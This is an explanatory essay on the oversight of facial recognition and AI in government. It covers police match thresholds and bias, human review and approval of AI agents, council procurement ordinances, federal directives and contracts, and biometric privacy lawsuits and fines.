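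At 0.80, the rate for white women was 0.1%, so the rate for Black women was almost 100 times as high. That ratio is unreliable because the rate for white women is so close to zero. The 9.9% figure is more reliable, with a margin of error of about five percentage points.

Suppose police use this threshold to search for 1,000 unidentified Black women, of whom only 100 have a photograph in the gallery. The software would find about 99 of the 100. It would also propose strangers in about 89 of the other 900 searches, so nearly half of the searches with a result would point to the wrong person. For white women, it would propose strangers in only about one of the 900. The real figures could be worse, because the national database is about 100 times the size of the test gallery and police pictures are often less clear.

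The Home Office received draft findings in March 2024, according to *Police*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Jones, 2026). Police chiefs learned of the bias that September, according to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, and the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold for matches. This greatly reduced the bias, but it also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit", and the council reversed its decision the following month.

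At 25,000 searches a month, that fall would mean about 10,500 fewer searches a month that gave police anyone to investigate. It isn't clear how many real suspects the police lost. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 reduced detection by only about 7 percentage points, far less than the drop that police saw. Many of the missing results may have been strangers, in which case losing them was an improvement. Or police pictures may be so much worse than the test pictures that genuine matches also score low. The council could have found out by rerunning, at the higher threshold, a sample of old searches whose outcomes it knew.

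Police had a serious reason to object, since a missed match can leave a rapist or murderer unidentified. No force had reported a wrongful arrest from these searches by November 2025, but nobody knows how many people officers questioned after a false match. Pete Fussey, who once reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of the technology, asked whether facial recognition is useful only if its users accept the bias.

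Better software might have made the choice easier. The police were using version 5.5 of Cognitec's software when the company was already selling version 5.9, and Cognitec said its upgrades had significantly reduced bias, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The Home Office has since bought a different algorithm, which it says can run at settings with no significant differences between groups.

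The higher threshold was easy to abandon because detectives saw its drawback whenever a search came back empty, while the people it protected never learned that a search might have named them. The organisation that set the threshold also answered to the forces that disliked it, and it could change the setting without telling the public. Even the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, heard about the bias only in late November 2025, which it called disappointing in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). In Detroit, by contrast, a department that wanted looser rules would have to wait four years.

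### What a second look can catch

The Home Office relied on human review to contain the bias. A trained operator compares the faces, an investigating officer checks them again, and both must seek other evidence before acting. Jones said in January 2026 that these safeguards had always been in place.

UK police had written safeguards for facial recognition, but in November inspectors reported that some investigators hadn't known a match was only intelligence and needed further enquiries (Bot Mutiny, *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests*, 2026). Others didn't do enough to corroborate a match, and in a small number of cases officers relied on one too heavily and took inappropriate action. Users had also uploaded blurred pictures and pictures with several faces. The inspectors found custody photographs that police should have deleted, so some people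 who shouldn't have been in the gallery were at risk of a false match.

The Federation of American Scientists warns that people may be unable to correct the software's mistakes, because it is often better than they are at comparing faces and makes its mistakes on the hard cases. A search of millions of photographs also returns the strangers who look most like the suspect, so even a conscientious reviewer may struggle to rule them out. New Orleans required two examiners to agree on every match, and two of its first five matches were still bad. Five matches are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that two examiners can agree on a bad match.

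Adding reviewers helps less than it seems to, because they all look at the same two pictures. If three reviewers each wrongly accepted 20% of false matches, and their mistakes were independent, all three would accept only 0.8% (0.2<sup>3</sup>). If the same lookalikes fool all of them, the figure stays close to 20%. Phone records that place the suspect in another city are more useful than a third opinion about the face.

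Police could also withhold the first examiner's decision from the second. Detroit already takes a similar precaution in its lineups, and it requires little extra work.

### Few travellers opt out

Some systems leave it to the person being scanned to ask for a human check. At American borders, citizens can refuse a face scan and ask an officer to inspect their passport instead. Very few do so, and Customs and Border Protection reports opt-out rates of 0.28% among air travellers leaving the country, 0.13% among those arriving by air and 0.21% among pedestrians, according to Biometric Update's *DHS expands biometric entry-exit, CBP to photograph all noncitizens at US borders*.

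If those figures include foreigners, who can't refuse, the opt-out rate among citizens is higher. But even if only half the departing passengers were citizens, just 0.56% of citizens would have opted out.

Many travellers probably like the convenience, but others may not know they have a choice. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that privacy notices varied between airports and that airline contractors were often unsure how to handle a refusal. A low opt-out rate is therefore weak evidence of consent. If a council let residents ask for a person instead of a chatbot, few would probably ask, and the council couldn't rely on those few to reveal the chatbot's mistakes.

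### When checking means doing the work again

An examiner reviewing a face match has everything needed for the comparison on one screen. A police supervisor reviewing a model's summary of a witness interview has to go back to the recording to find out what the model omitted.

Suppose an officer needs three hours to watch a two-hour interview and write a summary, and a model can write one in a minute. If a supervisor checks the summary by watching the whole recording, the force still saves an hour. If the supervisor spends five minutes reading only the summary, the force saves almost three hours, but the supervisor will catch only the mistakes that are obvious from the text. A force that bought the model to save time will prefer the five-minute check, just as British forces preferred the threshold that gave them more leads.

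Review by a person is harder when an AI agent takes many steps to complete one task. An agent looking for a flat might take 200 steps to open listings, compare prices and write to landlords. If the user spent 30 seconds approving each step, the approvals would take 100 minutes. Most people would soon start approving steps without reading them, and the record would still show that a person had approved every one.

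### Where approval can work

Approval is more practical when it applies to a few actions that are hard to undo. The tenant could let the agent search freely but require it to stop before paying a deposit. A software company could let an agent write code but have a programmer approve the code before it goes into the product. Police could use a model to sort evidence but still require a commander to approve an arrest.

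Each approval covers only part of what can go wrong. The tenant can quickly check the amount and the account name, but neither shows whether the flat exists. A programmer can read the changed lines and see that the automatic tests passed, but Rein found that code that passes can still be unfit for use. A commander who sees only a persuasive summary is in much the same position as an investigator who sees only a face match.

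Detroit's form for face recognition cases sets a better condition. Before an arrest, the investigator must record what else supports it, such as a DNA or fingerprint match, phone records or a witness statement. Two commanding officers then approve or refuse. They can judge whether the other evidence is good enough without deciding whether two faces look alike. Similarly, the tenant could check the landlord's name in the property register instead of relying on the agent's account of the listing. Requiring other evidence carries over to general-purpose models better than face comparison does, because the reviewer doesn't have to repeat the model's work.

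An employer can also measure whether its reviewers are paying attention. It could plant errors in their ordinary work, such as a false face match or a summary that leaves out an alibi, and count how many they catch. If they caught 60 out of 60, the employer could be 95% confident that they miss fewer than about 5% of errors of that kind. The test wouldn't cover kinds of error that weren't planted, but it would reveal a reviewer who approves everything.

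Someone other than the reviewer should also control whether the approval step stays in place. A manager with a backlog has the same reason to remove it that British police had to lower their threshold. A bank could require a second person to approve payments above a certain amount, and prevent both the agent and its user from switching off that requirement.

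## Controlling what governments buy

Without new powers over companies, a council that controls purchases can decide whether police get a system and set conditions while the supplier still wants the sale. But the council has to know that a department is about to acquire something, and police have obtained facial recognition in several ways that didn't look like purchases.

### Oakland's ordinance, step by step

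In 2016 the American Civil Liberties Union began a campaign for local laws that put surveillance technology under council control, and more than twenty cities and counties now have one. Oakland, California, passed its ordinance in 2018. The city banned facial recognition for its own departments a year later, so the ordinance mostly governs other tools, such as licence-plate cameras. A department that wants one has to go through these steps:

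1. Council approval. The council must hold a public hearing and vote before the department acquires the technology, even if it is free. The same goes for accepting a grant or donation, using an old tool for a new purpose, and signing an agreement to use somebody else's system.
2. Impact assessment. The department describes how the technology works, where it will operate, what it costs, how it could affect civil liberties and what the alternatives are. It also drafts a policy on use. A commission of residents reviews both documents and advises the council.
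3. Test evidence. The department reports the technology's record elsewhere, including known failures.
4. Contract terms. The policy sets out who may see the data, how long the city keeps it and who else may receive it. The ordinance voids any secrecy clause in a new contract that conflicts with these rules.
5. Renewal. The department reports every year on how it used the technology, and the council decides whether the benefits still outweigh the costs.

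Residents can ask a court to enforce the ordinance, and the threat of a lawsuit might have worried San Francisco's police more than the response to their five forbidden searches did.

The third step is the weakest. A system's record elsewhere is useful, but as Essex Police found, it can't replace a test of the buyer's own system. A council could instead demand test results for the version on sale, at the threshold the police intend to use and on pictures like their own. It has the most leverage before it signs, because a supplier that refuses loses the sale.

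Renewal gives the council some of that leverage back. When a contract ends unless the council votes to extend it, the burden of proof also moves from critics, who carry it under automatic renewal, to the department, which has to show that the system was worth having.

### How often councils refuse

No published study seems to have counted how often councils refuse or change a purchase. Individual cases suggest that changes are easier to win than refusals. In December 2025, Oakland's council approved a larger contract for Flock Safety's licence-plate cameras despite its privacy commission's opposition, but added limits on sharing the data.

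Counting refusals would understate the effect of these ordinances. Suppose police draft 40 proposals and drop 8 after the commission questions them. The council receives the other 32, changes 10 and refuses 2. It has refused only 6% of the proposals it received, but the ordinance has changed or stopped half of the original 40. To measure this effect, an evaluator would need the early drafts and a similar city without an ordinance for comparison.

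Departments also have to recognise which of their tools the ordinance covers. Young, Katell and Krafft studied Seattle's ordinance in *Municipal surveillance regulation and algorithmic accountability* (2019) and found notable cases in which city employees didn't realise that a surveillance tool relied on algorithms or machine learning. But a very broad definition can cover too many tools. San Diego narrowed its ordinance in 2024 after officials complained that it covered hundreds of technologies, more than a volunteer board could review.

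### Getting the software without buying it

Clearview AI, which has been sued and fined for copying photographs, gave individual police officers free trials. An officer could sign up with a work email address and start searching without a tender, an invoice or an item on a council agenda. BuzzFeed News reported in 2021 that people at more than 1,800 public agencies had used the software by February 2020, many of them on free trials and some without their superiors' knowledge.

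Federal managers were no better informed. In 2021 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported on 42 federal agencies that employ law enforcement officers. Fourteen used facial recognition systems belonging to states, local police or companies, and 13 of the 14 didn't have complete, up-to-date information about which ones their staff used. One agency told the GAO that its employees used no such systems, then polled them and learned they had run more than 1,000 searches.

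The GAO did another review in 2023, of seven agencies in the justice and homeland security departments. Staff at these agencies had run about 60,000 facial recognition searches with outside services before any of the agencies required training in the technology.

Suppliers can also add face recognition to a product that police already have. Axon, a body camera maker that publicly opposed the technology in 2019, supplied the cameras when police in Edmonton, Canada, tested it in December 2025. A force that rents its cameras from the company that stores its footage could get face searches through a software update. A council that reviews only new contracts would not review that change.

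A donor may pay for the technology instead. In Los Angeles, the retailer Target gave the local police foundation money for Palantir's data analysis software, which the foundation then gave to the police. In New Orleans, Project NOLA owned the cameras and the police received the alerts. Officers can also ask colleagues elsewhere to run a search, as detectives in Austin did.

Oakland's ordinance covers most of these routes because it applies to gifts, unpaid acquisitions, new purposes and agreements to use outside systems. An ordinance that applies only to purchases above a set price would miss nearly all of them. Even Oakland's can't ensure that officers report free trials. To prevent or detect those, a department has to block the websites, check its network records or ask its staff, as the agency in the GAO's report did.

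### Directive 026-11

The federal government had similar controls for a while. On 11 September 2023 the Department of Homeland Security issued Directive 026-11, which covered all of the department's uses of face recognition and face capture (detecting a face in a picture and extracting it). EPIC's *Complaint* (2026), from a lawsuit described below, quotes the directive's central limit, which barred the department from using the technology to "profile, target, or discriminate against any individual solely for exercising their Constitutional rights", or for indiscriminate or wide-scale surveillance.

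Other requirements resembled Oakland's steps. The directive set up a process to review and approve each use of the technology, and said a match shouldn't be the only basis for civil enforcement, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS removes directive on face-recognition and face-capture technologies from website*. It also required tests for bias and gave US citizens a right to opt out of face recognition in uses unrelated to law enforcement, unless the law required the scan.

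The directive disappeared from the department's website between 14 and 19 February 2025, within a month of President Trump taking office. The department held no public consultation and published no replacement. It has reportedly said that its policy hadn't changed, but EPIC argues that the department rescinded the directive and no longer treats it as in force.

The people the rule protected were worse off whichever account is right. If the department is right, the rule was still in force but the public could no longer read it on the official site, so someone an agent had scanned couldn't easily find out what the agent was supposed to do. If EPIC is right, limits that had lasted 17 months ended without an announcement.

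The department also archived a 2016 privacy policy for its mobile apps that month. That policy let an app collect personal information only if the department's mission directly required it, and staff had to document the reason.

### What Mobile Fortify can establish

In June 2025 the news site 404 Media revealed Mobile Fortify, a phone app that lets immigration officers identify someone by pointing the camera at their face. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had told its deportation officers in an email to use the app on people whose identity they didn't know. By February 2026 they had used it 100,000 times, according to a WIRED report that the Immigration Policy Tracking Project summarises.

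The app first sends the photograph to a matching service that Customs and Border Protection built for checking travellers. If the service finds no match, the officer can photograph the person's fingerprints and search a second database. Airline passengers who are citizens can decline a face scan at the border, but ICE gives people no chance to refuse a scan by the app, according to the department's privacy analysis. The department keeps the pictures for 15 years, including those of citizens and of people for whom no match was found.

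Published figures for the size of the database vary. 404 Media's *Inside ICE's Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images* puts it at 200 million images and reports that the app links records from the State Department, the FBI, border officials and the states. Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) counts more than 1.2 billion face images in the government databases that the app draws on. The two figures probably measure different things, since a database can hold several pictures of one person and a scan may not search all of them.

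A gallery this large requires an extraordinarily low error rate. Suppose the app searches 250 million images, and the search amounts to that many separate comparisons. To wrongly match only 1 in every 1,000 people who aren't in the gallery, the false match rate would have to be:

(1 ÷ 1,000) ÷ 250,000,000 = 4 × 10<sup>−12</sup>

That is one false match in 250 billion comparisons, a standard 250,000 times stricter than the one in a million that NIST uses to report many of its results. This is only a guide, because some algorithms search in other ways. The task is also harder when a street photograph shows someone who is frightened or turning away.

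At best, a match shows that a face closely resembles a picture in a government record. It doesn't prove who the person is, and the record may be out of date. A missing match proves even less, because a citizen who has never applied for a passport may have no picture in the database. ICE has nevertheless called the results of its facial recognition app a "definitive" determination of immigration status, according to 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*. A border official testified that the app had returned two different names for the same detained woman, and both names were wrong.

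The dates don't prove that the department removed the directive in order to release the app, though they allow for it. WIRED found that officials approved the app after the department had dismantled its central privacy reviews and removed its limits on face recognition. But the Immigration Policy Tracking Project dates the privacy analysis to 1 February 2025, when the directive was still online, so somebody was already planning the app under the old rules.

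The directive might not have stopped Mobile Fortify either, since it allowed face recognition that had passed review. But it would at least have let reviewers ask for test results and made it hard for ICE to treat a match as definitive.

### The same search on local officers' phones

Local police can now get a version of this technology without buying anything. The app Mobile Identify appeared in November 2025 for officers whose agencies have agreements to help with immigration enforcement. It displayed an instruction either to let the person go or to contact ICE. By February it was no longer in Google's app store, and it was unclear whether any department was using it, according to Just Futures Law (2026), a legal group that campaigns for immigrants.

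ICE had another version, the Task Force Module, which it launched in September 2025, according to a department document. Cox (2026) reported in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* that the agency plans to offer it to potentially more than a thousand local agencies. The module compares a face with more than 250 million records from the homeland security and state departments, according to Techdirt's *ICE Wants To Hand Out Its Unproven Facial Recognition Tech* (2026). The officer then sees either an instruction not to detain the person for ICE or a reference code to get more information from ICE. Anderson (2026) reported in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* that some local police already had access by June.

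The short instruction keeps personal details off the officer's screen, but an officer who sees only a code can't compare the two faces or notice that the match looks doubtful.

A city ordinance like Oakland's covers free acquisitions and agreements to use outside systems, so police would need a council vote before accepting the app. Few such cities will face the decision, because California, where many of the ordinances are, forbids its police to sign these agreements with ICE. The app will mostly reach places that have no purchasing rule.

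### Lawsuits and bills in late 2026

Illinois and Chicago sued the department on 12 January 2026. The Illinois Attorney General's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) challenged a "Biometric Scanning Policy", roving patrols and warrantless arrests. The state objected that the department was building a register of faces inside the country without warrants or consent, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP’s expanding biometric visual surveillance dragnet*.

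On 30 November Judge Sara Ellis dismissed the case without deciding whether the scanning was lawful. According to *Isabel’s afternoon roundup* (Miller, 2026), she found that the state and city had no standing to sue because many of the agents had already left Illinois by January and future misconduct was speculative. Ellis said she did not condone what the government had done and gave the plaintiffs until 1 February to file a narrower complaint.

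The dismissal shows why control before deployment matters. The operation in Chicago began in September 2025. The state took four months to sue and waited more than ten months for a ruling. By then, officers had scanned people and stored their pictures. Voting on the technology before the government buys it doesn't require anyone to predict where agents will go next.

Two other cases continue. EPIC and three people who had observed immigration agents sued in California on 24 July. They challenge the withdrawal of the directive and the 2016 app policy, and what they describe as a secret policy of recording protesters. In Maine, four observers want a court to stop agents from threatening to put them on watchlists and from using information collected because of their protests. The court denied them emergency relief earlier in the year, when the government blamed a few agents acting on their own.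 Protect Democracy's *Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction and Incorporated Memorandum of Law* (2026) argues that documents and testimony obtained since then show that agents routinely photograph observers' faces and licence plates with official approval. It does not ask the court to ban the face-scanning app.

The ICE Out of Our Faces Act, a Democratic bill from February, would bar ICE and Customs and Border Protection from acquiring or using face recognition. Neither that bill nor the broader one that members of Congress revived in September has become law. Opponents of the app have so far had to rely on letters and unofficial events. Human Rights Watch's *Technology Expands ICE's Capacity for Abuse* (2026) describes one such event, a "shadow hearing" that two House members held on 15 July.

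### Rules that need no vote to disappear

The department wrote Directive 026-11 without a vote in Congress, so it could also remove the directive without one. Oakland's council can repeal its ordinance, and New Orleans reversed its ban within two years. But in New Orleans the public knew what the council was considering and both sides argued about it before the vote, whereas in the federal case outsiders found out when a web page stopped working.

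Executive rules are still useful. Congress has never passed a general law on federal use of face recognition, so without the directive there would have been no department-wide limits in 2023 and 2024. An agency can also revise a rule quickly when a test reveals a problem, while a legislature may take years.

A legislature could put a few minimum limits in statute, such as a ban on enforcement based only on a facial recognition match, and leave the technical details to the agency. It could also require the agency to publish any weaker rule, with its reasons, at least 60 days before relying on it. An administration could still weaken the rules, but courts, reporters and legislators would know before officers started using the new tool.

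### The White House rules on buying AI

Executive rules of the same kind largely govern federal purchases of general-purpose models. In April 2025, the White House budget office issued two memoranda, M-25-21 on use and M-25-22 on purchasing. The first requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before deployment, assess its effects, monitor it, train its operators and give people a way to appeal, though agencies can waive these requirements. The second directs agencies to stop suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent, and to avoid contracts that make it hard to change suppliers.

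A third memorandum, M-26-04 of December 2025, covers large language models. It requires suppliers to meet the administration's principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality and to provide documents such as an acceptable use policy and a description of the model. These documents give a buyer some information about the product, but they don't set a minimum accuracy for any job. Such a minimum would be hard to write, for the same reasons that a model's summaries are hard to test.

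The purchasing memorandum doesn't apply to common commercial products with AI built into them, such as word processors. The exemption is understandable, because an agency can't run a full review every time an office program gets a new feature. But it leaves the same gap as when face search is added to a camera contract. Staff could start using a feature that no one bought as AI to summarise interviews.

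Compliance is another weakness. *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argues that Homeland Security and ICE have failed to meet even the administration's own minimal standards for disclosing how they use AI. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring agencies to inventory their AI uses, so a statute alone doesn't guarantee that agencies will comply. Rules not set by statute are easier to replace. The previous administration's memorandum on buying AI, for example, lasted about six months.

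### The Pentagon and Anthropic

These memoranda don't cover national security systems, where the contract may contain the most important limits. In July 2025 the US defence department signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with Anthropic, and similar ones with Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement.

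In January 2026 the department decided that its AI contracts should permit any lawful use. Anthropic refused to drop the two limits. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply-chain risk, which could also lose it business with military contractors. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation made under a different law.

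The department's best argument is that voters can remove a president and Congress can forbid a weapon, but nobody elects a software company. A commander also can't have a supplier decide during an operation whether a request fits its terms. Anthropic replied that its models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that the law hadn't caught up with what AI can do with data. An agency can lawfully buy location records and other personal data from brokers, and a model could combine them into profiles of millions of people.

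Experience with facial recognition supports Anthropic's second point. A contract that allows any lawful use is only as strict as the law, and in February 2025 the limits on Homeland Security's face scanning were in a document that its own officials could take down. The military's policy on autonomous weapons is also an internal directive.

OpenAI tried a different solution in its own agreement with the department that February. It said the contract referred to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons as they stood at the time, so later changes to them wouldn't loosen the contract's limits. This is a sensible way to keep a rule from being quietly withdrawn, but the parties can still amend the contract, and outsiders may never learn of a breach.

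A supplier's limits are a poor substitute for legislation. The company may change its mind, and the government may find another supplier, as police could when Amazon stopped selling them face recognition. But until a legislature acts, such limits may be the only ones officials can't remove by themselves.

### Limits on uses nobody has planned

A contract for a face search system can state its purpose in a sentence, and a new purpose usually needs new equipment or another database. A council may buy a general-purpose model to help write letters, and a month later someone in the same office may be using it to rank benefit claimants by their risk of fraud, without any new purchase. The supplier can also add abilities, so a model that only wrote text when the council approved it may later be able to send emails or search case files.

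The contract therefore has to restrict uses that neither side had in mind when they signed. A list of forbidden tasks will miss the ones nobody thought of. A list of permitted tasks is safer, but if it is short, the buyer loses much of the reason for choosing a general-purpose model. A more practical contract would leave routine work open and set limits by what could go wrong. For a city council, they might look like this:

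| What the limit covers | Possible contract term | Unplanned use that it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Effects on people | No use in decisions about arrests, benefits or jobs without separate approval | A manager asks the model which claimants to investigate |
| Data | No custody records, medical notes or interview recordings | An officer uploads a witness interview for a summary |
| Actions | The model may draft messages but not send them, make payments or delete files | Staff let an agent answer residents' complaints |
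| New features | The supplier keeps new abilities switched off until the city approves them | An update connects the model to the case file system |

The supplier can build some of these terms into the product. For example, it can switch off payments and new features for the whole city. But it can't reliably tell whether a paragraph about a claimant will influence a decision, so the city's own managers have to enforce that term.

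The department and the supplier may also both come to want a use that their contract forbids, because it would save the department time and earn the supplier more. They can then amend the contract between themselves. Oakland's ordinance addresses this by requiring a new public vote before the city uses an existing tool for a new purpose. A council couldn't hold a hearing for every new prompt, but it could require one whenever an amendment would let the model influence decisions about people, handle more sensitive data or act without a person's approval.

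## Lawsuits, fines and orders over data

A contract between a city and its supplier usually gives no rights to the people whose faces the software searches. Some laws let those people sue, and others let a regulator fine the company or order it to delete data. These remedies mostly come after a company has collected the face data, so they are most useful when other companies expect the same treatment and change their behaviour.

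### Suing without proof of harm

The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) covers fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of the eye, hand or face. Before a private company collects any of these, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. The company may not sell the data and must publish a schedule for destroying it. The Act exempts state and local government bodies and contractors working for them, an exemption that later helped Clearview AI.

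The Illinois General Assembly's *Right of action* lets people sue without waiting for a regulator to act. Someone who wins can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, or their actual losses if those are higher. The court can also order the company to pay their legal fees and to stop the violation.

The fixed sums matter because people rarely lose money when a company scans their face. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court let a mother sue the theme park company Six Flags for taking her 14-year-old son's thumbprint without proper consent. She didn't claim that anyone had misused the print, but under the Act the lack of consent was enough for her to sue.

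### What 100,000 people could cost

In 2023 the same court ruled against the restaurant chain White Castle, holding that every scan was a separate violation. An employer that made 100,000 workers scan their faces to clock in and out each day, without valid consent, would scan each worker 500 times over 250 working days.

| Way of counting | At $1,000 (negligent) | At $5,000 (reckless or intentional) |
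|---|---|---|
| Per scan: 100,000 × 500 | $50 billion | $250 billion |
| Per person: 100,000 × 1 | $100 million | $500 million |

Few employers could pay $50 billion. The court said that judges could award less and suggested that the legislature clarify its intent. In August 2024 Illinois amended the Act so that a company that repeatedly collects the same biometric from the same person by the same method commits one violation, and the person can recover at most once. Repeated disclosure to the same recipient also counts as one violation. An employer that had sent the scans to a payroll company without consent might therefore owe each worker for two violations, or at least $200 million in this example.

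A federal appeals court held in April 2026 that the limit also applies to lawsuits that were pending when the amendment passed, according to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026). The court reasoned that the amendment changed the damages but not the standards of liability, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's summary, *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company*. Illinois courts have final authority over Illinois law, so they could still disagree.

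The amendment cut the employer's potential liability by a factor of 500, but it probably didn't remove much of the deterrent, because a consent form costs almost nothing. Even if the employer saw only a one-in-ten chance of a successful lawsuit, the expected cost of skipping the form would be $100 per worker.

### Facebook's shutdown and the products Illinois can't buy

Facebook used to compare the faces in uploaded photographs with templates of its users' faces and suggest whom to tag. Illinois users sued in 2015. In 2019, soon after an appeals court let their class action go ahead, Facebook began turning face recognition off by default. A judge approved a $650 million settlement in February 2021. About 1.6 million people filed claims and received roughly $400 each, well under the $1,000 in damages set by statute. Facebook also agreed to delete the templates of Illinois class members who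 didn't give consent.

In November 2021 Facebook went much further than the settlement required, announcing that it would shut down face recognition on the social network worldwide and delete more than a billion templates. The company cited public concern and the lack of clear rules, and it was under heavy criticism over documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former employee. Fear of further lawsuits was probably one of several reasons. Facebook kept the underlying algorithm, and in 2024 its parent company, Meta, began testing face recognition again, to catch fraudulent advertisements that used celebrities' faces and to help people recover their accounts.

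The best evidence that the Illinois law changed deployment is that companies withhold products and features there that they offer elsewhere. In 2018 Google released an app feature that matched selfies with museum portraits, but left it out in Illinois and Texas. Sony doesn't sell Aibo, a robot dog that recognises its owners, in Illinois. When Amazon's Ring added face recognition to its doorbell cameras in late 2025, it excluded Illinois, Texas and Portland, Oregon. The local laws are the obvious explanation, because bad publicity or a change of strategy would have affected these products everywhere.

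These companies could have asked for consent instead of withdrawing the feature, but that isn't always practical. The owner of a doorbell camera can sign a release, but a courier who walks up to the door can't be expected to, so requiring consent comes close to banning facial recognition on cameras that scan passers-by.

Since 2009, Texas has required consent to collect biometrics for commercial purposes, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, but only its attorney general can sue. The attorney general filed the first lawsuit in February 2022 against Meta, which settled for $1.4 billion in 2024. Google settled for $1.375 billion in 2025, in a deal that also covered location tracking and private browsing.

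Texas collected far more money than the Illinois users did, but its lawsuits had less visible effect on deployment. Meta had announced its shutdown three months before Texas sued, and Google said its settlement required no new changes to its products. The law had some effect before anyone enforced it, since Google had already withheld its portrait feature from Texas. But a company may reasonably take more risks if it expects enforcement to depend on one official than if any of its customers can sue.

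### Clearview's American settlement

Clearview AI, which sells searches of faces copied from public websites, has faced most of the remedies available to regulators and private plaintiffs. The American Civil Liberties Union and five other groups sued it under the Illinois Act in May 2020.

The resulting agreement, ACLU's *Settlement Agreement & Release*, led to a court order in May 2022. The order permanently bars Clearview from giving private companies or individuals access to its database anywhere in the United States, with narrow exceptions. It also bars Clearview from giving Illinois state and local agencies access for five years, until May 2027. Clearview may still serve federal agencies, even in Illinois, and police in every other state.

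The agreement also required Clearview to delete its old face templates, but this achieved very little because the company could recreate them while working under the Act's exemption for government contractors. The agreement acknowledged that Clearview might already have done so.

Biometric Update reported that Clearview called the settlement a "huge win" because its government business survived. The ACLU was also pleased, because a law in one state had restricted sales across the country. Clearview had already promised a court in May 2020, while facing several lawsuits, that it would cancel its private customers' accounts. The lawsuits therefore probably ended most private use before the settlement, which kept those customers from coming back.

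Clearview still does business with government agencies, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement is now one of its largest clients. In 2026 the Bureau of Indian Affairs sought six accounts for missing-person investigations. The bureau's records show that Clearview was already in use there months before the procurement notice, according to Kimery (2026), in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement*.

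### Compensation in company shares

People in Clearview's database also brought class actions for money, but the company had little. A retired judge who mediated the talks said it couldn't pay a judgment of even tens of millions of dollars.

The two sides agreed instead that the class would receive the value of a 23% stake in Clearview if the company was sold or listed on a stock exchange. A court-appointed settlement master could also sell the stake or demand 17% of the company's revenue since the settlement's final approval. According to the class, Clearview was worth about $225 million in January 2024, which made the stake worth about $52 million. That would pay only about 52,000 people the Illinois rate of $1,000 each, but the class included everyone in the country whose biometric data was in the database.

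A district court approved the deal in March 2025 over the objections of a group of state attorneys general. Two class members appealed, arguing that the settlement did nothing to stop Clearview and that it was unfair to tie victims' compensation to the growth of the business that had harmed them.

The appeals court didn't accept either argument. The judges reasoned in *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* (Hamilton, 2026) that Clearview was unlikely to give up its business model in a settlement and that a trial might have used up its assets. But in July 2026 they set the settlement aside because it divided the fund unequally and nobody in the negotiations had represented only the people who would get the least. Each Illinois resident would have received ten shares, each resident of California, New York or Virginia five, and everyone else one share each. None of the eight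 original class representatives had agreed to the deal, and the lawyers had replaced them all.

Six and a half years after the first lawsuits, the settlement had been cancelled and the class had received no money. Fixed damages put pressure on a company that can pay them, such as Facebook. Once the likely award exceeds a company's value, raising it adds little pressure, and the victims have a reason to want the company to prosper.

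### European fines that nobody collected

European regulators imposed larger penalties. Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because the company hadn't complied, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. These fines total €95.7 million. Several of the regulators also ordered Clearview to delete Europeans' data. The Dutch regulator's orders effectively required it to stop operating in the EU, according to the Library of Congress's *Face-Recognition Company Clearview AI Fined for Violating EU's General Data Protection Regulation* (2024).

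Clearview hadn't paid any of this by April 2025, according to a joint investigation described in Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025). The company has no offices or assets in the EU that a regulator could seize, and no treaty makes American courts enforce such fines. The Greek consulate in New York tried to serve Greece's decision, but no company representative turned up to receive it. One Greek official said the regulator never expected payment and had chosen the maximum fine to "name and shame" the company.

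Orders to delete data were no easier to enforce. Clearview's former chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, said the company couldn't delete French residents' data because a photograph doesn't reveal where someone lives. That makes it hard to find every French resident, but it doesn't excuse the company from deleting the data of people who identify themselves. Clearview already does something similar in Illinois, where residents can send in a photograph to have their faces blocked from search results.

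The British case has moved slowly because Clearview contested it. The Information Commissioner fined the company £7.5 million in May 2022 and ordered it to delete UK residents' data. A tribunal ruled in October 2023 that the Commissioner had no jurisdiction, because Clearview's customers were foreign law enforcement and government agencies. ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025) reports that a higher tribunal reversed that ruling two years later. The higher tribunal held that Clearview's processing was related to monitoring UK residents' behaviour, and that serving foreign governments didn't exempt a private company from British law.

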